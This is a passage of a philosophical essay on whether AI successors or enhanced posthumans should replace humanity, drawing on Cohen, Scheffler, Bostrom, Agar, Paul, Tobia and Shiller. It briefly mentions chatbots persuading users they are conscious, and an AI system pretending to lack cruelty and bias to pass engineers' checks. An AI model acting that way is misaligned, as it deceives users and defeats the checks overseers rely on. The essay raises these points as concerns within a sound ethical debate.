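Another defence of preferring our own kind does not depend on taking sides. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Davies explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that, on this view, we shouldn't destroy a beautiful statue to make an even more beautiful one, because the statue matters as a particular thing with its own history, and not only for its beauty. Cohen also recognised a more personal kind of attachment. He had a shabby pencil eraser that he had used for most of his career, and he would not have wanted to replace it with a perfect new one.

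Davies tests the idea on close relationships, where he thinks people hold it most firmly. Companionship is part of what makes a marriage good, and most married people could probably find someone who would provide it more efficiently. Few look for such a person, because they want companionship with their spouse. Davies adds that someone who would drop a friend for a new one with more of the same good qualities was never sincere about the friendship.

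If humanity is a valuable thing, Cohen gives us a reason not to exchange it for something better. This reason covers future people more easily than the argument from family does, because preserving humanity includes making room for new people, just as preserving a wood includes letting new trees grow.

Cohen didn't think his bias was absolute, so a large enough improvement could outweigh it. This is a serious problem when the successors might be very numerous. If we count existing things at twice their ordinary value, we would favour keeping humanity over successors who would be one and a half times as good, but not over a civilisation that fills the galaxy with a million times as many happy lives. Even counting humanity at a thousand times its value wouldn't be enough.

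The best reply is that such a civilisation wouldn't need to take our place. A reader of Panickssery's essay half-seriously proposed that ordinary human life should keep everything within a billion light years, and that people with grander ambitions should have the rest. Another reader thought that only about ten billion light years were within reach. Even then, humans would keep only about a thousandth of the reachable volume. If successors can have the other 99.9% without replacing anyone, the number of happy lives they could lead is a poor argument for replacing us.

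Cohen's view allows some changes. Davies cites Jonathan Pugh and colleagues, who point out that some enhancements respect what is already valuable and others may be necessary to preserve it. Daniel's memory implants, for instance, help him remain the man his family knows. Davies also considers whether a person who became vastly more intelligent would lose interest in an unaltered partner. He thinks this is a real danger but that Agar exaggerates it, since very clever people can enjoy simple activities and intelligence isn't the only source of shared interests. The danger also matters less to someone whose relationships are not central to how she sees herself.

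### Scheffler on humanity's future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how much our present lives depend on there being people after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after you die. He also borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile, so humanity will die out without anyone dying early. Scheffler expects that many activities would then seem pointless. There would be little reason to begin a long search for a cancer cure, and even reading and music might lose some of their appeal. He concludes that in some respects the survival of people who don't exist yet matters more to us than our own.

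He is guessing about how people would react, and some might garden and play the piano as happily as before. But he is surely right about long projects. Ruth's choir would have to consider whether to train any more young singers, and soon there would be no young people left to join.

The implications of Scheffler's argument for AI successors depend on the project. A physicist in the infertile world might be greatly comforted to know that conscious machines would finish her theory, but a cancer researcher would not, since software doesn't get cancer. The last humans in Tegmark's scenario also have no human descendants, but they die content because they expect their robotic children to carry on what they cared about. So if all we need is someone to continue our projects, Scheffler's cases may support leaving AI successors.

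In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler also appeals to love of humanity. This gives him a reason to want human beings in particular to survive, because we can't satisfy a love for one thing by supplying another. He thinks, much as Cohen does, that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. It would be odd to say that someone loves the Welsh language if they don't mind whether anybody speaks it in fifty years.

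### Whether the same reasoning would excuse racism

Singer replied to Williams that people caught up in racial and religious conflicts also ask which side you are on, usually to silence anyone who questions the fight. The objection also applies to Panickssery. If we replace "kind" with "race", her view becomes a wish most of us find repellent, that one's own race should not give way, even peacefully, to kinder and cleverer people of another race.

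Williams answered that racists seldom offer race alone as their reason. They say that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, which is false, whereas we say openly that we helped someone because she was a human being. This answer is not enough, because a racist who dropped the false claims and said he simply preferred his own race would still be a racist.

It helps more to ask how someone uses a preference. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education, but he may not give her better marks if he is her examiner. The worst of racism is what it does to living people, who lose jobs, homes, votes and sometimes their lives. A wish for humanity to continue needn't take anything from anyone, just as Welsh speakers who want their grandchildren to speak Welsh do no harm to English speakers. If we never create AI successors, we deprive nobody of a life. Some philosophers think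 that we still have a reason to create happy beings, but even they rarely say that we wrong the ones we don't create.

A man who regrets that fewer children of his race are being born has an objectionable attitude even if he harms nobody, because he treats a trivial difference as a deep one. The children he doesn't welcome have everything he could sensibly value in his own, and his attitude insults their parents, who are his neighbours. Whether a preference for humans over AI is objectionable in the same way depends on how different the AI systems are. If they had no childhood, no friendships and no lives separate from one another, the difference would not be trivial.

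The more closely successors resemble us, the harder it is to defend a preference against them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in "Our Fellow Creatures" (2005) that belonging to the same species is too weak a relation to justify the kind of partiality we show our families. Perhaps he is right about species membership alone, but people share much more than that, and Isa shares a good deal of it. She has parents who raised her and a great-grandmother whose letters she reads. A choir that excluded her because she runs on a computer would behave much as a choir that excludes people because of their race.

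Once conscious AI systems existed, they would also have claims on us, whatever we had been entitled to prefer beforehand. Parents may decide against a third child for almost any reason, but if she is born, they may not feed her less than their other children.

### Loyalty to the living and loyalty to the species

Matthew Barnett, who would give AI systems some control of the future, distinguishes everybody now alive from the human species, which includes all the genetic descendants that present people might have. Talk of "our own kind" tends to confuse the two. Barnett says he feels much more loyalty to the living, and he uses this to argue for developing AI sooner. He argues that faster medical progress might save old people who will otherwise die, and that delaying AI for the sake of people who don't exist yet would sacrifice those old people. He accepts that the benefit has to be weighed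 against the dangers.

A rough calculation shows how that weighing might go. About 60 million people die each year, which is 0.75% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. But if a year's delay also reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more living people than it let die, even if we gave no weight to future generations. Loyalty to living people may therefore be a reason for either speed or caution, depending on the size of the risk.

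Barnett also argues that if we choose our allies for practical reasons and are willing to include future beings, we should choose future AI systems over our biological descendants, because the AI systems will probably be far more powerful. He doesn't think morality rests on such calculations. It would be strange to call this choice loyalty, since loyal people don't change sides whenever a stronger party appears. It may not be prudent either, because very powerful allies would have little need for us.

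The two loyalties are also harder to separate than Barnett suggests, because living people have wishes about what happens after they die. Ruth wants great-grandchildren, and wants them to have a world to live in. Someone who kept her healthy until 150 but made Daniel's generation the last would serve only some of her interests. So loyalty to the living gives us at least an indirect reason to care about the species, as long as most of the living care about it.

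### Two attempts to explain the dispute away

Hanson thinks that preferring our own kind to AI is a mistake with an evolutionary cause. In his view, evolution left people ready to fear and fight rival groups, and AI sets off this instinct even though AI systems are our descendants rather than our rivals.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit applies the same sort of explanation to the successionists. He lists several sources of distress about AI besides the guilt of people who build it. People are sad to think of human skill becoming obsolete, and they dread extinction. They also dislike being on the losing side of history, and they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve this distress to spread whether or not they are true. People can assemble such ideas from existing ones, such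 as contempt for human cruelty, the fight against bigotry, a belief that progress is inevitable and the picture of AI systems as our children. He adds that chatbots may spread these ideas too, since some chatbots gain from persuading users that they are conscious.

One reader complained that it is bad form to speculate about opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit conceded that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about beliefs in AI doom. He had said at the start that he would not examine whether successionist claims were true, and he put his short list of objections to them in an appendix.

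Hanson and Kulveit could both be right about the psychology, and we still would not know whether humanity's replacement would be good. Evolution also explains why Ruth loves Daniel, but learning this gives her no reason to love him less.

Such explanations are more useful against beliefs about facts. Suppose someone is certain that AI systems will be murderous, or that they are already conscious. If we learn that fear or comfort would have made her certain whatever the evidence, she should re-examine the evidence. But a preference isn't a belief about the evidence. Panickssery openly attributes hers to biology, so Hanson's explanation can't surprise her.

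### What the public thinks

Panickssery expects that most people share her preference. Another contributor to the discussion guessed that opinions vary too much for any outcome to appeal to more than half the population. Both could be right, because most people could reject replacement and still disagree about what they want instead.

Opinion polls give some indirect evidence. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. But the 64% includes both people who want superhuman AI once it is safe and people who never want it, and only the second group might be expressing a preference for their own kind. The word "controllable"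 also suggests that respondents were thinking of AI as a tool rather than as an heir.

In an older survey, from November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about two ways of altering people. One was a brain implant that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. 56% thought its widespread use would be a bad idea for society, and 13% thought it would be a good one. The other was gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease. 30% were in favour, 30% were against, and most of the rest were unsure. So people were much warier of raising abilities than of preventing illness, although neither change would have made anyone posthuman by most standards.

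Neither survey asked whether people would accept successors who were conscious, kind and safe. That question would have to state plainly that nobody would die early or be forced to take part. Otherwise, someone who objected to killing would give the same answer as someone who wanted the future to be human.

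## By whose standards a transformation could be an improvement

The Americans who told the Pew Research Center that brain implants would be bad for society were judging by the values they had in 2021. People who grow up with implants may judge differently, partly because the implants will have shaped what they care about. If we judge a transformation only by the values people had before it, we may reject it merely because it is unfamiliar, but almost any transformation that makes people content will count as an improvement by the values they have afterwards. If a treatment replaced Ruth's love of music with a love of long division, she would think the change was an improvement, no matter how much she had lost.

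### Growing up as a model for becoming posthuman

Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman can be good for us even by our present standards, in a letter answering an article by Agar in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published the letter together with one by James Hughes as *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (Hughes and Bostrom, 2007). Bostrom compares the chance to become posthuman with an infant's chance to become an adult. A baby can't value friendship, novels or doing a job well, but it is still good for her to grow into someone who can.

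Bostrom borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis to explain how something can be good for us when we can't yet appreciate it. Roughly, something is a value to you if and only if you would desire to desire it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. (Desiring it isn't enough, because a smoker may crave cigarettes and wish he didn't.) Suppose Ruth has never heard a string quartet, but would want to love quartets if she knew them well. On Lewis's theory, quartets are already among her values. Bostrom suggests that some of our values may likewise be things only posthumans could fully grasp.

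Extending the theory this far raises a difficulty. Ruth can get to know quartets with the brain she has, but if she needs a posthuman brain to get to know posthuman music, the new brain may also change what she wants. If it did, we couldn't tell whether she had discovered a value she already had or acquired a new one.

Bostrom's more ordinary example avoids this problem. Most of us would much rather stay healthy than become sick and demented and die, and we don't stop wanting this at seventy. He estimates that if lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years, or a yearly risk of death of about one in a thousand. Fully satisfying this very common wish would already give us posthuman lifespans.

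Growing up differs from having a child because it happens within one life. When Ruth hopes that Daniel will surpass her, she hopes for someone else's good, whereas she received the benefits of her own growing up. Bostrom's comparison therefore fits Daniel's implants, and also his upload if he survives the procedure, but not Isa or the AI system that looked after Mira. The comparison avoids the objection that a child's life doesn't keep its parent alive, but it works only if the same person still exists after the change. It also understates how much an adult may have to give up, since a baby has no marriage, friends or half-written book.

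### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the way things already are. In one experiment they cite, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then offered them the chance to swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that this may only show how quickly people become attached to what they are given.

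The results of a survey of Californian electricity customers are harder to explain that way. Some customers had much more reliable service than others, and researchers asked everyone to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service. It would be a remarkable coincidence if most people in both groups already had the service that suited them best.

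Bostrom and Ord designed their test to detect the same bias in judgments about enhancement. Applied to intelligence, it goes as follows:

1. Assume that we have a medically safe way to raise everyone's intelligence, and ask whether the long-term consequences would be good overall.
2. If someone answers no, ask her whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence safely instead.
3. If she answers no again, she must think that our present intelligence is better than both a bit more and a bit less, which makes it what mathematicians call a local optimum.
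4. Ask her why evolution should have left us at just that point.

Very few of the possible levels of a trait can be local optima, so it is unlikely that we are at one by luck, and anyone who thinks we are needs to give a reason. Bostrom and Ord don't claim that this is impossible, as the passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test* shows. A man who thinks his shoes would be worse a size larger or a size smaller isn't biased, because he bought them to fit his feet. Similarly, people have made schools, jokes, games and friendships to fit human minds, so some parts of our lives might get worse if our minds changed in either direction.

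Bostrom and Ord can answer that we could buy new shoes, and that the price is only a transition cost. Their second version of the test, the double reversal test, deals with such costs. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors can offset the damage with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Most people would approve, since this keeps us as we are. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, so everyone will become a little cleverer than people were before the accident. Few people would want to undo the therapy to prevent this. But then it is hard to see why becoming a little cleverer would have been bad before the accident.

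This is a good argument for small increases, but it doesn't support radical enhancement. Someone may want her bath two degrees warmer but not fifty, and saying we aren't at a local optimum means only that some small step would be an improvement. The test also covers only the consequences of a change. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some changes would be wrong even if their consequences were good, and the test doesn't address Cohen's reason for keeping valuable things that already exist.

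Bostrom and Ord also use childhood to weaken the bias, in an argument that the philosopher John Danaher describes in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014). Children want to play hide-and-seek, climb trees and read comics. They lose most of these desires as they grow up, which is slightly sad, but few adults wish they had stayed children. If maturing was good once, why would it be bad to mature again? Human adulthood might be a second childhood that we would one day be glad to have left behind.

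The people who are glad to have grown up are adults, though, and they judge by adult values. If someone had told Daniel at eight that he would one day prefer talking about heating bills to climbing trees, he might have asked to stay eight. We don't think his parents should have agreed, so the values a person has before a change are not always decisive. But we are confident about this because we have seen how people turn out when they grow up, and we have no such evidence about becoming posthuman.

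### Agar on human values and lost selves

Agar rejects radical enhancement but accepts moderate enhancement, which improves our abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. His view rests partly on what he calls species-relativism, the view that some experiences are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. Dogs have much better noses than we do, but this gives us no reason to want to enjoy the smells they enjoy. Agar thinks that posthumans' better minds likewise give us no reason to adopt their values.

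Bostrom agrees that we needn't adopt a value just because some posthuman holds it, since a posthuman could be brilliant and morally corrupt. He claims that fully realising some of our own values, such as health, would take posthuman abilities. Agar, in a rejoinder that Vaccari quotes in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, compares Bostrom to someone who is ready to buy a house "sight unseen". The comparison is fair for posthuman music but not for a long and healthy life, because we already know a good deal about being healthy.

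Agar also gives a reason for valuing achievements within the human range. We enjoy watching a great sprinter partly because he does what we do, only much better, and we can imagine being in his place. If technology let someone run at a hundred miles an hour, watching him might be more like watching a car. Enhanced athletes might come to love such races, but Agar thinks we should decide about enhancement using the values we have now, not the ones we would acquire by enhancing ourselves.

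His most serious objection concerns identity. As Danaher explains it, Agar thinks our memories of our lives are crucial to who we are, and that we use our present mental abilities to rebuild them each time we recall them. If radical enhancement changed those abilities enough, our earlier lives might seem too trivial to remember. Suppose Daniel spent thirty years becoming a good chess player, and after enhancement he could learn as much in a second. He might lose interest in those thirty years and in the friends he played with, and eventually forget them. The person living that excellent enhanced life might then no longer be Daniel.

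Agar therefore doubts that becoming posthuman would be like growing up. Children acquire their abilities gradually, through practice and effort, whereas an implant that replaced the parts of the brain used for mathematics could work almost at once. He also defines adulthood as the stage of life at which a person can make final decisions about how to live. Childhood prepares for that stage, so a child's plans don't have the authority of an adult's. If another stage of maturity lay ahead of Daniel, his present plans would be as provisional as a child's. He might wonder why he should finish his novel if his later self will think of it as we think of finger painting.

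Parents can help children through this uncertainty because they know roughly what adults care about, but the first posthumans would have no posthuman parents. Agar adds that one radical enhancement might make people want another, leaving them in perpetual childhood, always preparing for a maturity they never reach.

### What the critics of both sides establish

Danaher objects that Agar comes close to settling the question by definition. If adulthood is defined as the stage at which nobody has higher authority over your plans, no later stage can improve on it. But Daniel has a practical problem whether or not we accept Agar's definition. If he expects to change his mind about almost everything in ten years, he has less reason to start a project that takes thirty.

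Danaher's better objection is that Agar compares enhancement with the wrong alternative. Agar imagines a healthy adult in the middle of a life he values, but at 85 Daniel may have to choose between enhancement and death. Agar says only that radical enhancement might destroy a person's identity, so even a small chance of surviving it could be better than none. This argument supports enhancement as a last resort, like a risky operation, but gives a healthy man of forty much less reason to want it.

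Species-relativism also supports Agar's case less than it first appears to. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) accepts that human bodies and feelings limit what human societies can value, but points out that people still disagree a great deal within those limits. It may also be natural for humans to resent human limits. If so, we can have entirely human reasons for wanting to exceed them, since we can have human values without valuing being human. Agar admits that people do want longer lives and greater abilities, but worries that we might satisfy these desires at the expense of others, such as our attachments to the people we love. That worry about a trade-off is sensible, but it doesn't depend on species-relativism.

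Hughes tries to avoid the trade-off by letting people decide for themselves. In his letter, he says that those who value their humanness should be free to keep it and others free to give it up. But he concedes that transhumanists need an account of the good life to make sure "we are in fact enhancing and not simply changing". He also asks when altering one's own brain would be like selling oneself into slavery, and whether posthumans should be free to remove all their fellow-feeling for ordinary people. He wants our descendants to keep the capacity for solidarity whatever else they choose. His standard therefore includes more than individual choice, since descendants who freely gave up that capacity would fail it.

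Vaccari attacks Bostrom's argument more directly. He accepts that we can choose something without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still have good reasons to try it, such as its being fairly safe and her liking to fly. But he argues that something unknown can't be a reason, so if we can't understand what a posthuman would value, we can't use those values as a reason for becoming posthuman.

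Greater ability doesn't guarantee a better life either. In an example Vaccari borrows from Allen Buchanan and colleagues, a woman called Cynthia understands other people's feelings exceptionally well. She could be an excellent social worker, but she uses her gift to sell retired people properties that don't exist. If millions of families chose enhancements according to different values, nobody could predict what sort of population would result. Vaccari also doubts that the values Bostrom calls ours are as common as he suggests, citing the scholar Ryuichi Ida's observation that people in Japan and other Asian countries have mostly responded to transhumanist ideas negatively or with indifference.

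Bostrom's claim is modest enough to avoid most of this criticism. He says that for most people there are some posthuman ways of living that could be good for them, not that every posthuman life would be good. Mira is posthuman by his broad definition because of her health, and people in Japan presumably don't want dementia either. Vaccari's criticism is much more effective against the claim that posthumanity as a whole would be better than humanity. We can judge Mira's treatment by standards Ruth already has, but not a population whose concerns Ruth couldn't understand.

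### A series of moderate enhancements

In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) proposes a way to reach radical enhancement that Agar might have to allow. If moderate enhancement is acceptable, society could adopt one set of moderate enhancements, wait until they became normal, and then consider another. Suppose each generation lived 15% longer than the one before, starting from an average of 80 years. The eighteenth increase would bring the average lifespan to about 990 years, although no generation would have lived more than 15% longer than its parents.

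A baby born late in this series would still need many enhancements at once to match her parents. Brennan therefore sets three conditions. A new enhancement must be moderate compared with the person's starting point, that starting point is what she is like at age two or later, and some enhancements must come before birth or in early childhood. These early changes would not cut her off from an earlier self, because people remember almost nothing from before age three and a baby has no settled values. If the next available enhancement would have a radical effect, society must stop.

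Even moderate changes can unsettle people. Brennan notes that some patients who receive deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease, develop new traits and wonder whether these come from themselves or from the device. He suggests that people who seek enhancement would be better prepared, because they would want and expect their minds to change, but he admits that there is no evidence for this yet.

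Brennan's proposal largely answers Agar's identity objection, since nobody loses a life's worth of plans and memories. But it also loses what was distinctive about Bostrom's comparison, because if every change within a life is moderate, the radical change happens between generations, as in the story of Ruth's family. We would then have to return to the comparison with parents to show that the eventual result is good for Ruth's generation.

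It also doesn't settle whose standards to use. Brennan concedes that people at the end of the series might feel little connection with us. We are much less interested in the lives of Homo erectus, probably our ancestor, than in those of other Homo sapiens. He describes this loss of connection as part of humanity's progress, and points out that each generation could stop if things were getting worse. But each generation would judge whether things were getting worse by values that earlier enhancements had helped to form.

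### L. A. Paul on choosing to become someone else

Becoming a parent also changes people in ways they can't foresee. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses it as her main example in *Transformative Experience* (2014). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, such experiences teach us what something is like, which we couldn't have learned any other way, and alter our core preferences and goals.

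Both changes interfere with the usual way of making a decision. On the standard theory, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be for her, weighs each by how likely it is, and chooses the option with the best expected result. But before Ruth had Daniel, she couldn't know what it would be like to love him. She had looked after other people's babies and listened to her friends, but Paul thinks such experience can't teach a woman what having her own child will be like for her.

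Even if Ruth could have known this, she would still have had to decide which preferences to count. Suppose that before having children she would rate a childless life 7 out of 10 and motherhood 5, while as a mother she would rate motherhood 9 and a childless life 4. Her earlier preferences favor staying childless, and her later ones favor having a child. She would be glad of her choice either way, because having Daniel would change her preferences and staying childless would not. So we can't find out which choice was right by asking her afterwards whether she is glad she made it.

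David Lyreskog and Alex McKeown apply this problem to enhancement in a paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. They argue that if an enhancement is transformative, it may be impossible to make an informed and rational choice to have it, although transhumanists often present enhancement as the clear-headed choice for anyone who weighs up the gains. They think the gap in knowledge could be much harder to close than it is for parents. Ruth lacked an experience that her brain was capable of having. But if an enhancement made possible thoughts that no unaltered brain can have, she might be unable even to conceive of what she was choosing.

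This depends on what the enhancement is for. Someone can decide to have a vaccine without imagining in detail what it is like not to get measles. If Daniel wants implants so that he can remember his grandchildren's names, he knows well enough what he hopes to gain, even if he can't foresee everything else that will change. The problem is much more serious if the whole point of an enhancement is an experience he can't imagine. Paul's argument is therefore weaker against Bostrom's appeal to health than against his appeal to values we can't yet grasp.

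Blackford is also less troubled by transformative choices, because people make them all the time. They join the army, train as doctors and get married, knowing that they will come to care about different things. This can be reasonable because they already value being open to change. But they can also observe other soldiers, doctors and married couples, whereas there are no radically enhanced people to observe. Blackford borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard and says that choosing radical enhancement would be more like a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself" than like training to be a doctor. He concludes that we should go forward in small steps and take stock after each.

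Paul suggests that a person may choose a transformative experience to find out who she will become. That could be a good enough reason for one adventurous adult, but it is a poor reason for transforming a whole population, since many people may not be curious about who they would become and might not be able to change back if they disliked the result.

Later preferences are still relevant, but we can give more weight to regret than to contentment. If people are content after a transformation, that is weak evidence in its favour, because the transformation may have produced their contentment. Regret is strong evidence against it, because people feel regret even though the transformation has shaped what they want. A transformation that removed the capacity for regret would therefore deserve particular suspicion, since people could no longer object to it.

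### The Phineas Gage effect

Agar and Bostrom both assume we can tell whether the same person would still exist after a change before we ask whether the change is good. Experiments by the philosopher Kevin Tobia suggest that people don't separate these questions. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He survived, but reportedly became much crueller, and some people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often cite the case to show that a big enough change in character seems to end a person's existence.

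In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) tested whether the size of the change was responsible. He recruited 140 people online and randomly gave each of them one of two stories. In one, Phineas was extremely kind before his accident, and the man who survived it was extremely cruel. In the other, Phineas was cruel and the survivor was kind. The change was about the same size in both stories.

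Participants then read that Art thought Phineas had changed but was still the same person, while Bart thought Phineas no longer existed and the survivor was somebody else. They rated their agreement from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart). The average was 2.61 when Phineas had improved and 3.26 when he had got worse. If the direction of the change had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time (p = 0.032).

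The effect was modest. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about the decline would give the higher score only about 60% of the time. Both averages were below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on the whole people thought that Phineas was still there even when he had become cruel, though they were less sure of it.

Tobia ran a similar experiment with another 140 people, using Parfit's young Russian, who means to give his land to the peasants but loses his ideals as he grows older. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land and later wants to give it to the peasants. Participants again saw more continuity when the man improved, with an average of 2.85 compared with 3.63 when he lost his ideals. (The published statistics for this experiment don't quite agree with one another, so the Gage experiment is better evidence.)

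Tobia finds the same pattern in fiction. In Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation turns Charlie, a man with an intellectual disability, into a genius, but the effect wears off. Readers tend to think the genius is still Charlie, but they see his decline as a kind of death. Yet Charlie ends up much as he began. If only similarity mattered, it would be odd to think that he survived the operation but not its reversal.

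Tobia's follow-up paper, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, reports an experiment suggesting that the direction of a change also affects people's ethical judgments about such cases. In a *Neuroethics* symposium on the paper, Jennifer Rowe suggests that people might be more willing to regard the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced his new character. If she is right, successors might seem more like our continuation simply because they were pleased with themselves.

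Tobia leaves open two interpretations of the results. One is that improvement and decline are irrelevant to whether a person survives but distort our judgments about it, in which case we should trust our reactions to such stories less. People who say that Gage is no longer Gage may only be exaggerating, as we do when we say that we are not ourselves today. The other interpretation is that value is part of what makes someone the same person, but this has awkward implications. The cruel Gage still seems to be his mother's son and to owe the old Gage's taxes, and it would be strange if becoming cruel could cancel a man's debts.

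Both interpretations create a problem for arguments about transformation. An optimist might say that posthumans would be humanity grown up, so we should welcome them, while a pessimist might say that they would no longer be us, so we should not. If their views about continuity were influenced by a prior judgment of whether posthumans would be better or worse, neither can use continuity as a separate reason. Moravec's description of machines as "ourselves in more potent form" may persuade people partly because potency sounds like an improvement.

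Tobia's participants judged changes in the characters of individual men. Nobody knows whether people would judge a whole population the same way after twenty generations, although it would not be surprising if they did. Anyone can check their own judgment by imagining an equally large change in the opposite direction. Someone who says that cruel successors would be too different from us to count as humanity can ask whether equally different but kinder successors would count. If they would, she is excluding the cruel ones because they are cruel, not because they are different. Their cruelty is an excellent reason to dread them, whether or not they are human.

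## Consent, force and people who stay as they are

Gentle and wise successors could still owe their place to a crime. If we judged a transformation only by the population at the end, we would overlook what people did to one another along the way.

### Alexander's alien fleet

Scott Alexander writes in *Should The Future Be Human?* that part of him would resist even AI successors who met all his conditions by being conscious, distinct individuals who cared about art. To explain why, he imagines a huge alien fleet on its way to Earth. Intercepted messages show that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. They are far ahead of us technologically and presumably have hopes and dreams like ours, but we might still defeat them with a science-fiction trick such as a microbe or a computer virus. Alexander bets that even Larry Page would want us to use it.

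He doubts that this would make anyone a speciesist. It would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than who is more advanced, and aliens who would kill us for our planet are not as superior as they think.

We would fight just as hard if the crew turned out to be humans whose ancestors had been taken from Earth thousands of years ago. So the story doesn't support a preference for our own kind, but it does suggest that people without that preference can refuse to die to make room for better beings. It is harder to say whether we should make room if nobody attacked us.

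### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should. He rules out forcing replacement on living people against their wishes, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Humanity would end because people had artificial children instead of natural ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. His argument runs roughly as follows:

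1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness and the capacity for love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and arbitrary bias.
3. We should make a comparatively small sacrifice if it would leave future generations much better off, even when our choice changes who will exist. (Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.)
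4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would support much better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, since the last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company.
6. Therefore, once we can create such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller doesn't settle how strong this "should" is. He says we might do nothing wrong by refusing, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having natural children, but he thinks replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

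He accepts that someone may reasonably doubt premise 1, especially whether we could ever know that a machine was conscious. He replies that this doubt doesn't affect the moral question, because better science might remove it. Until then, though, it matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do. If we wrongly judged machines to be conscious, we would have left the planet to nobody, and no one would be there to correct the mistake.

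Shiller supports premise 2 by pointing out that our failings come from evolution, which favoured survival over well-being. An artificial mind needn't get cancer, but cruelty and bias are harder to leave out, because current AI systems learn from human writing, which contains plenty of both. Engineers would also have to check that they had left these traits out, and a clever system might pretend to lack them.

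The most interesting dispute is about premise 3. Shiller derives it from a principle that few people would reject, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Even this principle is tricky to apply, because climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born if we keep polluting. If their lives are worth living, we haven't made them worse off, because they would otherwise never have existed. Shiller argues that if polluting is still wrong, it must be because we chose a lower overall level of well-being over a higher one, and that we should then also choose the artificial creatures, whose level would be higher than ours.

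Polluting might instead be wrong because we owe whoever comes after us the conditions for a decent life. A landlord mustn't let a house with a dangerous boiler, whoever the tenant is, but he needn't search for the tenant who would enjoy the house most. Similarly, we could have a strict duty not to leave our successors a ruined planet but no duty to find the happiest possible successors.

Shiller has a second argument for treating benefits and harms alike. Almost any large policy will do some harm in the far future, so if benefits counted for nothing, we could hardly do anything. This shows that benefits must have some weight, but not that they have enough to justify ending humanity.

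The word "comparatively" in premise 3 is also a problem. Even a comfortable extinction would harm people who wanted grandchildren, but if an artificial utopia lasted a million years, almost any harm to a few generations of humans would be comparatively small. The principle alone would then seem to favour sterilising people who refused to cooperate. Shiller rejects force, so he needs a further principle that limits what we may do for the sake of future well-being. A critic can then ask whether other considerations, such as the love of humanity that Scheffler describes, also limit it.

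Shiller also considers whether our imperfections make life better. He answers that we don't teach children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later, and that we could give artificial creatures as much imperfection as is good for them. He replies to those who would rather improve humans that starting from scratch will probably be easier, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space.

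Shiller concedes more in his reply to people who value humanity for the sake of diversity. He says that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. In that case humanity needn't die out, and the dispute is about how much of the Earth it should keep. The number of humans might not stay small. Ten thousand people who doubled their population every fifty years would number eight billion in less than a thousand years. Unless they chose to have fewer children, someone would have to stop them, which would require the force that Shiller rules out.

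John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial children could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This is a reason to create them, but not a reason to stop having human children.

### Four paths to the same population

Suppose that in the year 2500 a billion happy, kind software people live on Earth and no biological humans do. A visitor could not tell by looking at them which of four histories had led to this.

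| Path | Who could complain | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Everyone who died | Losing their lives |
| Imposed sterility | Everyone alive at the time, especially those who wanted children | Interference with their bodies and the loss of a family |
| Economic pressure | Families who would have refused if refusing had cost less | Having to choose between a livelihood and the children they wanted |
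| Free choice by each family | Nobody, if people understood the choice and could easily refuse | Some might regret the result, but no one wronged them |

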